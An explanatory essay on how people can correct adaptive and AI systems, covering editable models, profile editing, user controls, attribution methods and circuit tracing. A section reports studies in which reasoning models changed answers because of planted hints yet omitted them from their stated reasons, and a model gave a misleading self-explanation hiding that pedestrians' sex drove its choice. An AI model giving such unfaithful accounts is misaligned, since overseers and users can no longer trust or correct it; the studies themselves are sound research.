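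The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time anyone could see it. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of heart disease appeared to lower the risk, presumably for similar reasons. The additive model was no less accurate than a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the additive model scored 0.86 and the random forest scored 0.85.

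A doctor can correct such a model by changing the curve. In an invented example, the model starts at −2.0, adds 0.5 for a patient's age and subtracts 0.4 for her asthma. The total of −1.9 corresponds to a 13% risk of death. If the doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −1.5 and the risk 18%. Every other patient with asthma gets the same 0.4 added back, and nobody else's prediction changes. The doctor therefore knows whose predictions will change, and by how much, before she makes the correction. She would not know this if she relabelled a few patients and retrained the model.

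She does not know whether zero is the right number. The records contain few patients with asthma who went without special care, so the true value has to come from medical knowledge. If she tests her edited model on the old records, its accuracy may fall slightly, because the patients with asthma in those records survived.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for this work called GAM Changer. A doctor can select part of a curve and smooth it, level it or make it rise steadily. In one example, the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia moved implausibly between the ages of 81 and 87, and an edit replaced this with a gradual rise. As the user edits, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patient the change affects. It also keeps a history, so a later user can read the reason for an edit and undo it. Doctors used the tool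 to examine and fix models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. Seven data scientists who evaluated it found it easy to use and said it suited their work.

The evaluation did not test whether the edits led to better care, and its participants were professionals. A doctor also knows something about asthma that is missing from the model. Users of a mail sorter or a news recommender know their own tastes, but they may not know which words in a profile represent those tastes.

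### When editing makes things worse

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, tested this with YourNews, a site that learns a list of weighted keywords from the articles a person reads and recommends new articles with similar words. Users could see the keywords, strike out any with a click, and add their own. The site reordered the news after every change, so users saw the effect at once. Ahn and colleagues expected the immediate feedback to prevent the damage that an earlier study had found when users had to wait for the results of their edits.

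Ten graduate students played the part of analysts collecting news on two subjects, school security and contaminated food. Each used the editable version for one subject and a version with a hidden profile for the other. The editable version did worse:

| | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles users collected that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Share of main events covered, contaminated food | 75% | 60% |
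| Share of main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |

The site's own recommendations also got worse. One student removed 15 keywords, and only 30% of the top 20 recommendations were then relevant. Two others working on the same subject left the profile alone and got 94% and 100%. Removing a keyword seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky studied another news site from the same university and also concluded that people should edit their profiles with caution.

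The keywords were readable, so a lack of transparency cannot explain the result. Editing them is difficult because a word like "school" may occur in hundreds of articles, and a user who removes it can't foresee which of them will drop down the list. YourNews helped somewhat by showing an article's important words when the user pointed to its title. In interviews, the students said that these words were more useful than the view of their whole profile. They also complained that editing the profile did not give them enough control.

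The study may understate the value of editing. The students were researching subjects that Ahn and colleagues had chosen, so they could not draw on the knowledge of their own lives that makes users good at correcting systems. They also wanted new information by the second session and were frustrated by repetition. A student who deleted the keywords of a story she had already read would get fewer articles that the study counted as relevant, though perhaps more of what she wanted. But these reasons can't explain the whole result, because the editable version also led to reports that covered fewer events.

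Other results favor editing. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searched 15% better when they could see and change the terms that a search engine added to their queries. In the earlier news study, editing tended to improve poor profiles and spoil good ones. A user who opens her profile because of bad recommendations is more likely to have a poor one. If so, letting her reach the editor from a bad recommendation may be safer than prompting her to tidy up a profile that works.

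### Large neural networks

Additive models suit tables of features that already mean something to people. A chatbot's language model takes in text and has billions of weights, and a single unit inside it may respond to several unrelated things. Nobody can plot such a model as a set of curves, so researchers have instead made parts of these networks readable and, in some cases, editable.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) split a network's internal activity into a larger number of features, each tending to respond to one recognisable thing. They trained a classifier on a small language model to tell from a short biography whether someone was a nurse or a professor. They chose training data in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so the classifier learned to rely largely on gender. It got the profession right only 62% of the time on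 a balanced set of biographies.

They then identified the features that most affected the classifier's answers. A person looked at examples of text that activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to the job. Features that responded to words like "she" were judged irrelevant, so the researchers switched them off. Accuracy rose to nearly 89%, and to 93% after some retraining. The final accuracy was as good as that from training on balanced data, although the researchers used none to make the correction. Switching off these features is much like Alice removing "Thursday", except that nobody could read this model beforehand.

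However, only the features involved in one task had to make sense, and the person judging them had to be able to recognise a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The method that finds the features also introduces its own errors, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations still partly applies.

Concept bottleneck models are closer to what Rudin asks for, because their designers build in the readable part from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. To classify a restaurant review, the model first scores it for concepts such as "overpriced" and then combines the scores using readable weights. If a user thinks that price should not count, she can set that weight to zero. The resulting classifiers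 were about as accurate as ordinary ones. But the network that decides whether a review expresses "overpriced" is as opaque as before. When the model has to write text instead of classifying it, it also needs unnamed units for everything the named concepts leave out.

Efforts to read a general-purpose model have not gone as far. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful trace covers only one prompt, so it is a very detailed local explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained new language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero. Simple skills, such as closing a quotation with the right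 mark, then depended on a few connections that a person could follow. The restriction made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers did not manage to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Rudin's followers can answer that many adaptive systems do not need a large network. A thermostat has only a few inputs, and even a mail sorter can work well by adding up evidence from words. When a system does need a large network, designers can still keep the user model outside it, in a form people can read. A chatbot's saved memories are ordinary sentences, and a company could store each one with its date and source, as Kay proposed. A user whose chatbot has the wrong home town could then find the entry, see which conversation it came from and delete it. If the town is right but the chatbot mentions it in every answer, the saved memories will not help her,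 because the weight she wants to reduce is somewhere in the network.

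## The case that controls and tests matter more than explanations

If a chatbot keeps mentioning a user's home town, she could correct it without finding which weight is responsible, provided it had a setting that stopped it from bringing up where she lives. She could switch the setting on and see whether the town came up again. On this view, people can correct an adaptive system without knowing the reasons for a decision or having a readable model, if the system's controls have predictable effects and someone checks that those effects occur.

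In 2017, when many people hoped that European law would give them a right to an explanation, Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that explanations could fail people in the same way as privacy consent. Few people read the privacy policies that websites ask them to accept, but their click still licenses the company to collect their data. Explanations could produce a similar "transparency fallacy", because most people have too little time, money and expertise to use them, and someone who does understand an explanation may have no power to change anything. Edwards and Veale would put more effort into designing better systems, and into letting regulators and campaign groups examine a system as a whole. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they accepted that useful explanations were more feasible than people commonly thought, but still warned that explanations might offer only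 the illusion of a remedy.

The point about expertise is less persuasive for a mail sorter than for a credit score, because Alice uses her sorter every day and can learn how it behaves. The point about power applies to both. If a chatbot suggests restaurants in Singapore and correctly explains that it did so because of an old trip there, the explanation doesn't help the user unless she can also stop the suggestions.

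### What each control can correct

Designers can offer several kinds of control, which suit different faults:

| Control | What it can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | A mistaken action, along with whatever the system learned from it | Faults with another cause |
| Reset | Everything the system has learned from this user, including faults she hasn't noticed | Anything it learned from other people |
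| Switching adaptation off | Unwanted changes from now on | What it has already learned |
| Non-adaptive mode | All effects of personalisation, for as long as the mode is on | Faults in the standard version |
| Direct preference settings | A particular rule, such as "mail about hockey goes to sports" | Cases that no setting covers |
| Appeal to a person | Shared data or rules that the user can't change herself | Anything that person has no authority to change |

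Switching adaptation off is easy to confuse with a non-adaptive mode. If Alice switches off her sorter's learning, it keeps using the ratios it has, so "meeting" still counts 10:1 for "project". In a non-adaptive mode, the sorter would ignore the ratios and leave all her mail in the inbox in order of arrival.

Undo can do more than its name suggests. Suppose that the message Alice accidentally dragged from "sports" to "project" last month contained the words "hockey" and "meeting" once each. Here are invented word counts that fit the ratios used so far, ignoring the tiny change in the size of the folders:

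| | "hockey" in sports / project | Ratio | "meeting" in project / sports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before undo | 15 / 1 | 16/2 = 8:1 sports | 9 / 0 | 10/1 = 10:1 project |
| After undo | 16 / 0 | 17/1 = 17:1 sports | 8 / 1 | 9/2 = 4.5:1 project |

"Bob" still counts 2:1 for "project". The odds that Bob's message belongs in "project" were 2 × 1/8 × 10 = 2.5. After the undo they are 2 × 1/17 × 4.5, or about 0.53, which means a 65% probability of "sports". Alice has corrected the decision that annoyed her by undoing a different one, without needing to see any ratios. One message has this much influence only because she has so little mail containing these words.

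Reset sets every count to zero. Each ratio becomes (0 + 1) / (0 + 1), or 1:1, and the sorter can only guess. Reset removes the false evidence from "Thursday" even though Alice never knew about it, but it also removes the good evidence from "budget" and "playoffs". If the sorter saved a copy of its counts every day, she could go back to the day before her mistake and lose only a month of learning.

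Both controls work well here because the sorter learns from Alice alone. Edwards and Veale say that withdrawing one person's data from a model trained on many people is unlikely to change it much, since designers try to stop such models from depending on single examples. They imagine a woman whose fitness tracker data has helped a model to associate certain readings with a rare illness. To remove the association, she would have to persuade the other people with similar readings to withdraw their data too. A user of a large recommender can therefore clear her own history, but she can't remove what the recommender has learned from other users.

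Someone at the company has to act on errors in shared data. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google Maps reviewer who complained that the app kept placing her home on another continent and that nobody responded to her corrections. Other reviewers had excluded toll roads and ended up on one anyway, or had picked a scenic route and found that the app switched them to the fastest. These people knew which control they wanted, but it didn't work.

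### Whether people want control more than reasons

Eiband and colleagues also asked people what help they wanted. They collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, turned the common complaints about automated decisions into short scenarios, and showed these to 286 people. When the problem was Facebook's choice of posts, respondents asked for more ways to control the feed 43 times and for explanations 18 times. They asked another 20 times for posts in chronological order by default, which is a non-adaptive mode. Netflix users mostly wanted to know more about a film, such as its plot, and cared less about why Netflix had recommended it. A few people had made their own reset by opening a new account.

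Most respondents were young, and the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and social media. People may also ask for controls because they have used controls before and have never seen a good explanation. Still, the answers suggest that if designers could add only one of the two to a news feed, more of these users would choose controls.

An experiment can show whether people act on this preference. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, started from an earlier finding that people often abandon a forecasting model once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. They asked participants to predict how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, from nine facts about each student. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical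 model, which, they were told, missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. They knew what information the model used but got no reasons for its individual forecasts. What varied was how far they could change those forecasts if they chose the model:

| Study | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
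| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

The laboratory study had 288 participants, including an additional group who saw every forecast and could use it however they liked. The online study had 816. In both studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors on average and earned more than people who could not. Those allowed to move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average, and those allowed up to 2 moved it by only 1.3.

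This is good evidence that people will rely on a model they cannot see into if they have some control over it, but much weaker evidence that control lets them correct the model. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the better results to more people using the model, and note that human adjustments to such forecasts often make them worse. Moving each forecast by 2 percentiles can't do much to reduce an average error of 17.5. The studies also compared having control with having none, and did not compare control with an explanation. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. So user satisfaction doesn't prove that a company's controls work, and somebody has to test them.

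### Proving that a system followed its rule

One test is whether a system does what its maker says it does. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, wanted to make this test possible even when the rule is secret. A tax authority, for example, can't publish the signs of fraud it looks for without helping people avoid them. Publishing the rule also wouldn't be enough, because a taxpayer could still wonder whether the authority had used it in her case or picked her on a whim.

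They call the property they want procedural regularity. A system has it if four things are true:

- It used the same rule for every decision.
- Its operator fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result could control any random choices.

To prove this without revealing the rule, the operator uses two tools from cryptography. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It is a short code, computed from a file, that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without giving the information away. The procedure has four steps:

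1. Before making any decisions, the operator publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. For each decision, it publishes a commitment to the inputs and another to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome.
4. If someone challenges a decision, a court can make the operator open the envelopes and check their contents against the published codes.

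The proofs can also show that the rule has particular properties, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different, or that the rule uses certain data only for certain purposes. In principle, the owner of a learning thermostat could get proof that it stopped using her phone's location after she turned that feature off. She would not have to understand the rest of its schedule or trust the manufacturer's claim.

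Adaptive systems make this harder. Kroll and colleagues observe that if a system updates its rule after every decision, any rule it discloses is immediately out of date. Their method requires the system to record, as an input, everything it takes from its surroundings. For Alice's sorter, the fixed rule would be the method of counting and multiplying, and the inputs would include all the word counts as they stood on Monday. The company could then prove on Friday how the sorter made Monday's decision, using a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. This takes extra computing, and Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications.

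A sorter that faithfully applies a bad ratio for "Thursday" would pass all of these checks. Kroll and colleagues state clearly that such a proof doesn't show that the rule is good. Procedural regularity can show that a control is connected to something, but to find out whether the control helps, someone has to look at the results users get after using it.

### Testing YouTube's buttons

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, did this for YouTube. Volunteers donated their data through a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. For some of them, pressing it sent YouTube one of its own four kinds of negative feedback. For a control group, it sent nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected one, using a program trained on people's judgements of which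 videos were alike. The study drew on more than half a billion recommendations to about 22,700 people. Compared with sending nothing, the four signals prevented this share of the unwanted recommendations:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

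YouTube replied that the study did not account for how its systems work, and that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of "Don't recommend channel", which promises only to remove one channel, but it is less convincing for "Not interested". Someone who presses that button because she is tired of a subject cannot predict its effect if YouTube applies it only to a single video.

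Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result with simulated users. Each automated account watched many videos on one topic and then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, though none of the controls had much effect on the suggestions shown beside a video. The simulated users were more persistent than most people and did not keep watching similar videos while using the control, so the button may do little for someone who presses it only occasionally. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% did not know the button existed.

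Topic lists that users can edit, such as the one Guo and colleagues describe on Instagram, should be easier to test than a "Not interested" button, because it is clearer what deleting a named topic should do. A tester can delete "dolphins" and count the dolphin videos before and after.

These audits can show that a button fails but often can't show why, a weakness Kroll and colleagues identified in all tests that treat a system as a closed box. Knowing why matters more to YouTube's engineers than to its users, who mainly need to know which buttons are worth pressing.

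### Knowing which control to use

The main problem with this view is that a user may not know which control she needs, and she can waste a lot of time trying them even if each one is predictable. Undo would have fixed Bob's message, but Alice has forgotten the accidental drag and has no reason to connect it with Bob. She could reset the sorter, but it would lose everything it had learned correctly. If she added a rule for the word "hockey", it would miss a message about the playoffs that didn't use that word.

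Defenders of controls can answer that users can deal with many faults without diagnosing them. Someone fed up with a feed can switch to chronological order without knowing what went wrong. Designers can also put the controls next to the mistake. Eiband and colleagues found that Facebook already had some of the options people asked for, but kept them in a menu. They point to a design tool with three buttons, "Not this one", "More like this" and "Surprise me", which let people react to a suggestion without analysing it.

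Another answer is to leave the diagnosis to specialists. If a regulator or a campaign group finds that a recommender misreads a whole class of users, the company can fix the fault for all of them, including those who never noticed it. Edwards and Veale prefer this to relying on individuals, though they admit that data protection authorities are often short of money and technical staff. Leaving diagnosis to specialists also doesn't help with a fault that exists only in Alice's copy of her mail program.

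For faults like that, Edwards and Veale see more use in explanations than their title suggests. They accept that people often need some explanation to challenge a company's decision. They also recommend explanations that let people change the inputs and see what happens to the result. They cite an experiment in which people completed tasks better with explanations centred on the user's own case than with explanations of the whole model, even when both contained the same amount of information.

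A mail program could build this into its undo button. It could go through Alice's recent actions, work out where it would have filed Bob's message without each one, and show her the action that changed the result: "If you had not moved this message to 'project' on 4 May, Bob's message would have gone to 'sports'. Undo?" Alice would know which control to use, but only because the program had given her a counterfactual explanation.

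## Whether the reported reasons are the real ones

When Alice's mail program traces the misfiling of Bob's message to one of her actions, it has checked the link by recalculating. Explanations of more complicated systems are often not checked this way, and a user who acts on a false explanation will correct the wrong thing.

Suppose that a chatbot keeps suggesting restaurants in Singapore months after its user flew home. An explanation could come from four sources:

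| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Which stored notes, rules and model version the system used | How a neural network weighed the notes |
| Post hoc feature attribution | How the answer responds to the changes that someone tried | How it responds to other changes |
| The model's own account | What the model writes when someone asks for its reasons | Whether those reasons drove the answer |
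| Trace of the internal computation | Which parts of the network affected this answer | Anything the trace can't read, and all other answers |

For a system that follows written rules, the log may be all anyone needs. If an office fan turns on because a "hot" rule fired at 26°C, a record of the temperature and the rules is enough to reproduce the decision. For a neural network, the log only lists the notes the system used, and even that list may be incomplete, as with ChatGPT's sources. Finding out which notes affected the decision, and how much, requires one of the other three sources.

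### LIME

One way to find out what mattered is to change the input and see what happens to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a method called LIME, which works on any classifier without looking inside it. To explain a decision about a piece of text, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes many variants of the text by removing words at random.
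2. It runs the original model on each variant and records the output.
3. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the original text.
4. It fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few words. The weights of the words are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

arg min over g, of: L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, π_x) = the sum, over all variants z, of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

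The original model is f, and the simple one is g. The list z′ records which words are present in the variant z, and π_x(z) measures how close z is to x. L is large when g disagrees with f on variants close to x. Ω penalises complexity in g. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of words g can use.

"Why Should I Trust You?" applies LIME to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Anyone can check this explanation against the training data, where 99% of the examples containing "Posting" were about atheism.

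LIME can also fail, as Ribeiro and colleagues themselves explain. If the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it. The explanation also depends on which parts LIME removes. A model that calls sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so removing patches won't reveal the reason. LIME can at least measure how well its simple model fits the variants, and a designer could show that figure to the user. The weights may also change with a different random set of variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty.

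### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Applied to a decision, they imagine that the factors arrive one at a time. Each factor gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival. For factor i out of n,

φ_i = the sum, over all sets S of other factors, of: |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

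v(S) is the output when only the factors in S are present, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S arrive before i.

Ten factors can be added in 3,628,800 orders, so software usually estimates each factor's average effect from a sample of them. It also needs a way to represent an absent factor, since a lender's model can't run without a value for income. SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, fills in values from other people in the data. The scores then add up to the difference between this person's result and the average result, which makes them look like a full account of the decision.

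### When either of two facts is enough

Suppose the chatbot has stored two notes, "visiting Singapore in March" and "wants a hotel near Marina Bay", and either one is enough to make it suggest restaurants in Singapore. In May, the user is back home and deletes the note about the visit. The chatbot keeps suggesting restaurants in Singapore because it still has the note about the hotel. She may reasonably conclude that deleting notes doesn't work.

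A deletion test removes one factor at a time. Removing either note alone doesn't change the output, so both notes score zero, which would suggest that neither affected the answer.

Shapley values give a different result. If the visit note is added first, it changes the answer from "no Singapore" to "Singapore" and gets a credit of 1, while the hotel note gets 0. If the hotel note is added first, the credits are reversed. Averaged over both orders, each note gets one half. This correctly shows that both notes were involved, but a user who reads "50%" might expect deleting one note to halve the problem.

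Now suppose the chatbot suggests Singapore only if it has both notes. In either order, adding the first note changes nothing and the second gets all the credit, so each again averages one half. In this case, though, deleting either note would have solved the problem.

LIME gives an answer between these two methods. Take each of the four combinations of notes once, and let the simple model have a starting value as well as a weight for each note. The result depends on how quickly a variant's closeness falls as notes disappear:

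| Score for each note | Either note is enough | Both notes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, if closeness falls to 1/4 without one note and 1/16 without both | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| LIME, if all four combinations count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What happens when the user deletes one note | Nothing | The suggestions stop |

Each of these scores correctly measures something different, and the deletion test even predicts what the user will see. But in the first case she needs to know that she must delete both notes, which a list with one score per note cannot show. A counterfactual explanation can show this if whoever computes it tries removing notes together.

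### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

The chatbot example might look like a special case, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case, as income can, and the comparison data include some values further away.
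- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The scores add up to the difference between this result and the average one, and if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does another popular method, Integrated Gradients.

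Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her credit score. She needs a rule for interpreting the attribution, such as "a positive attribution means that more income helps". We can judge the rule by how often it is right when more income helps and how often it is right when more income hurts. Tossing a coin gets 50% on each, and always answering "helps" gets 100% and 0%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule, if we count its worst performance over all the models in the class, the two figures can't add up to more than 100%, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

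Suppose a lender scores customers on income alone, and an applicant scores 50 when the average customer scores 40. The attribution for her income is +10. Because this figure compares her with other customers, it is the same whether another £1,000 of income would raise her score by a point or lower it by a point. If she had scored 40, the attribution would have been zero, even if a small increase in income would have changed her score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry requirements had no effect on the results.

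A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that depend only on the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

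The theorem does not rule out every method. Attributions are reliable for linear models, which include Alice's sorter once we take logarithms of its ratios. For very small changes, the model's gradient (the slope of its output at the case being explained) gives the right answer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions when features are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. In the chatbot example, the two notes would score 1 as a group in both versions.

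Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a precise question and then running the model as many times as it takes to answer it. For one question about ten features, they calculated that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never report a false one, provided that the model's output can't change too abruptly. That is a lot of runs, but a chatbot's notes are easier to test than continuous features because each note is either there or not.

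### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

A chatbot user is more likely to ask the chatbot why it suggested Singapore than to run LIME. Many chatbots also use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The model produces this reasoning the same way it produces any other text, so someone has to check whether it names the factors that affected the answer.

To check whether a model reports its real reasons, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and its reasoning should mention the hint. An early test of this kind, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model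 not trained for reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, but the rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint also made a great difference:

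| Hint | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation", the model chose this answer | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79% |

The hint about a previous conversation had the lowest rate, and it is the closest to what an adaptive chatbot does, since such a chatbot works from past conversations all the time. This is only an indirect reason for caution, because the hint was a false claim about an exam question, and no one tested whether the models would also fail to mention a real memory about a trip.

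Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a cruder keyword search. The reasoning mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, and the final answer mentioned it about 29% of the time. He takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask for reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

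These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39%, Chua and Evans found 59%, and Young, whose hints were more explicit, found 75%. Judging the same responses by another method raises Young's figure to 95%. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to all 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. It would therefore be unwise to treat any one number as a measure of a model's honesty, or to assume that the newer closed models behind many chatbots have similar rates. But all of these studies found many cases in which the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

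The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason. Reasoning models did better than others on this test too, but still made such errors.

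### Tracing the computation inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to follow the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a language model gets from one prompt to one answer:

1. They train a large set of features, each responding to something recognisable such as Texas, to imitate the model's neurons.
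2. For the chosen prompt, they substitute the features for the neurons. They copy the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on at each point, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one. The strength of a connection is the activity of the earlier feature times the weight between the two.
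4. They remove minor features and connections. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. A person labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's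 own explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they expected.

The last step is essential, because the graph describes the substitute rather than the original model. Without error terms, the best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next word as the original in only about half of the test cases. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms close this gap only for the prompt in question. Nobody can interpret the error terms, either. Lindsey and colleagues were satisfied with the result for about a quarter of prompts, and they say that even for those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

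Because an attribution graph copies the model's attention patterns, it also can't explain why the model moved information from one part of the prompt to another, only show that it did. This matters for adaptive systems. If a chatbot uses an old note about Singapore to answer a question about dinner, the user mainly wants to know why it used that note at all, and an attribution graph would probably leave out much of the answer.

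Later work has made the graphs easier to produce. Anthropic released its tools for models with public weights in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping and labelling, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, though human experts still had to work out the final diagram. The features have also improved, but slowly. In a test on 100 prompts, the best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) had a replacement score of 0.62, compared with 0.58 for a simpler design. A score of 0.62 means that about 62% of the influence on the answer ran from the prompt through readable features, and the rest came through error terms.

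Even after step 4, a graph may contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so it is a tool for researchers. A company might use one to investigate a fault that many users report, but it could hardly show one to Alice.

### Whether an imperfect explanation is good enough

Defenders of local explanations can reply that these tests are too strict. A user who wants to stop suggestions about Singapore doesn't need to know every cause of them. If the chatbot cites the note about her visit as the reason, and deleting that note stops the suggestions, the explanation was useful even if it left out other influences.

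Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this reply into a test. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation of each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

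gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 30%, because its error rate falls from 20% to 14%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

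However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Someone who believed the explanation and wanted to correct the model would have argued about intervention, even though the sex of the pedestrians had changed its decision.

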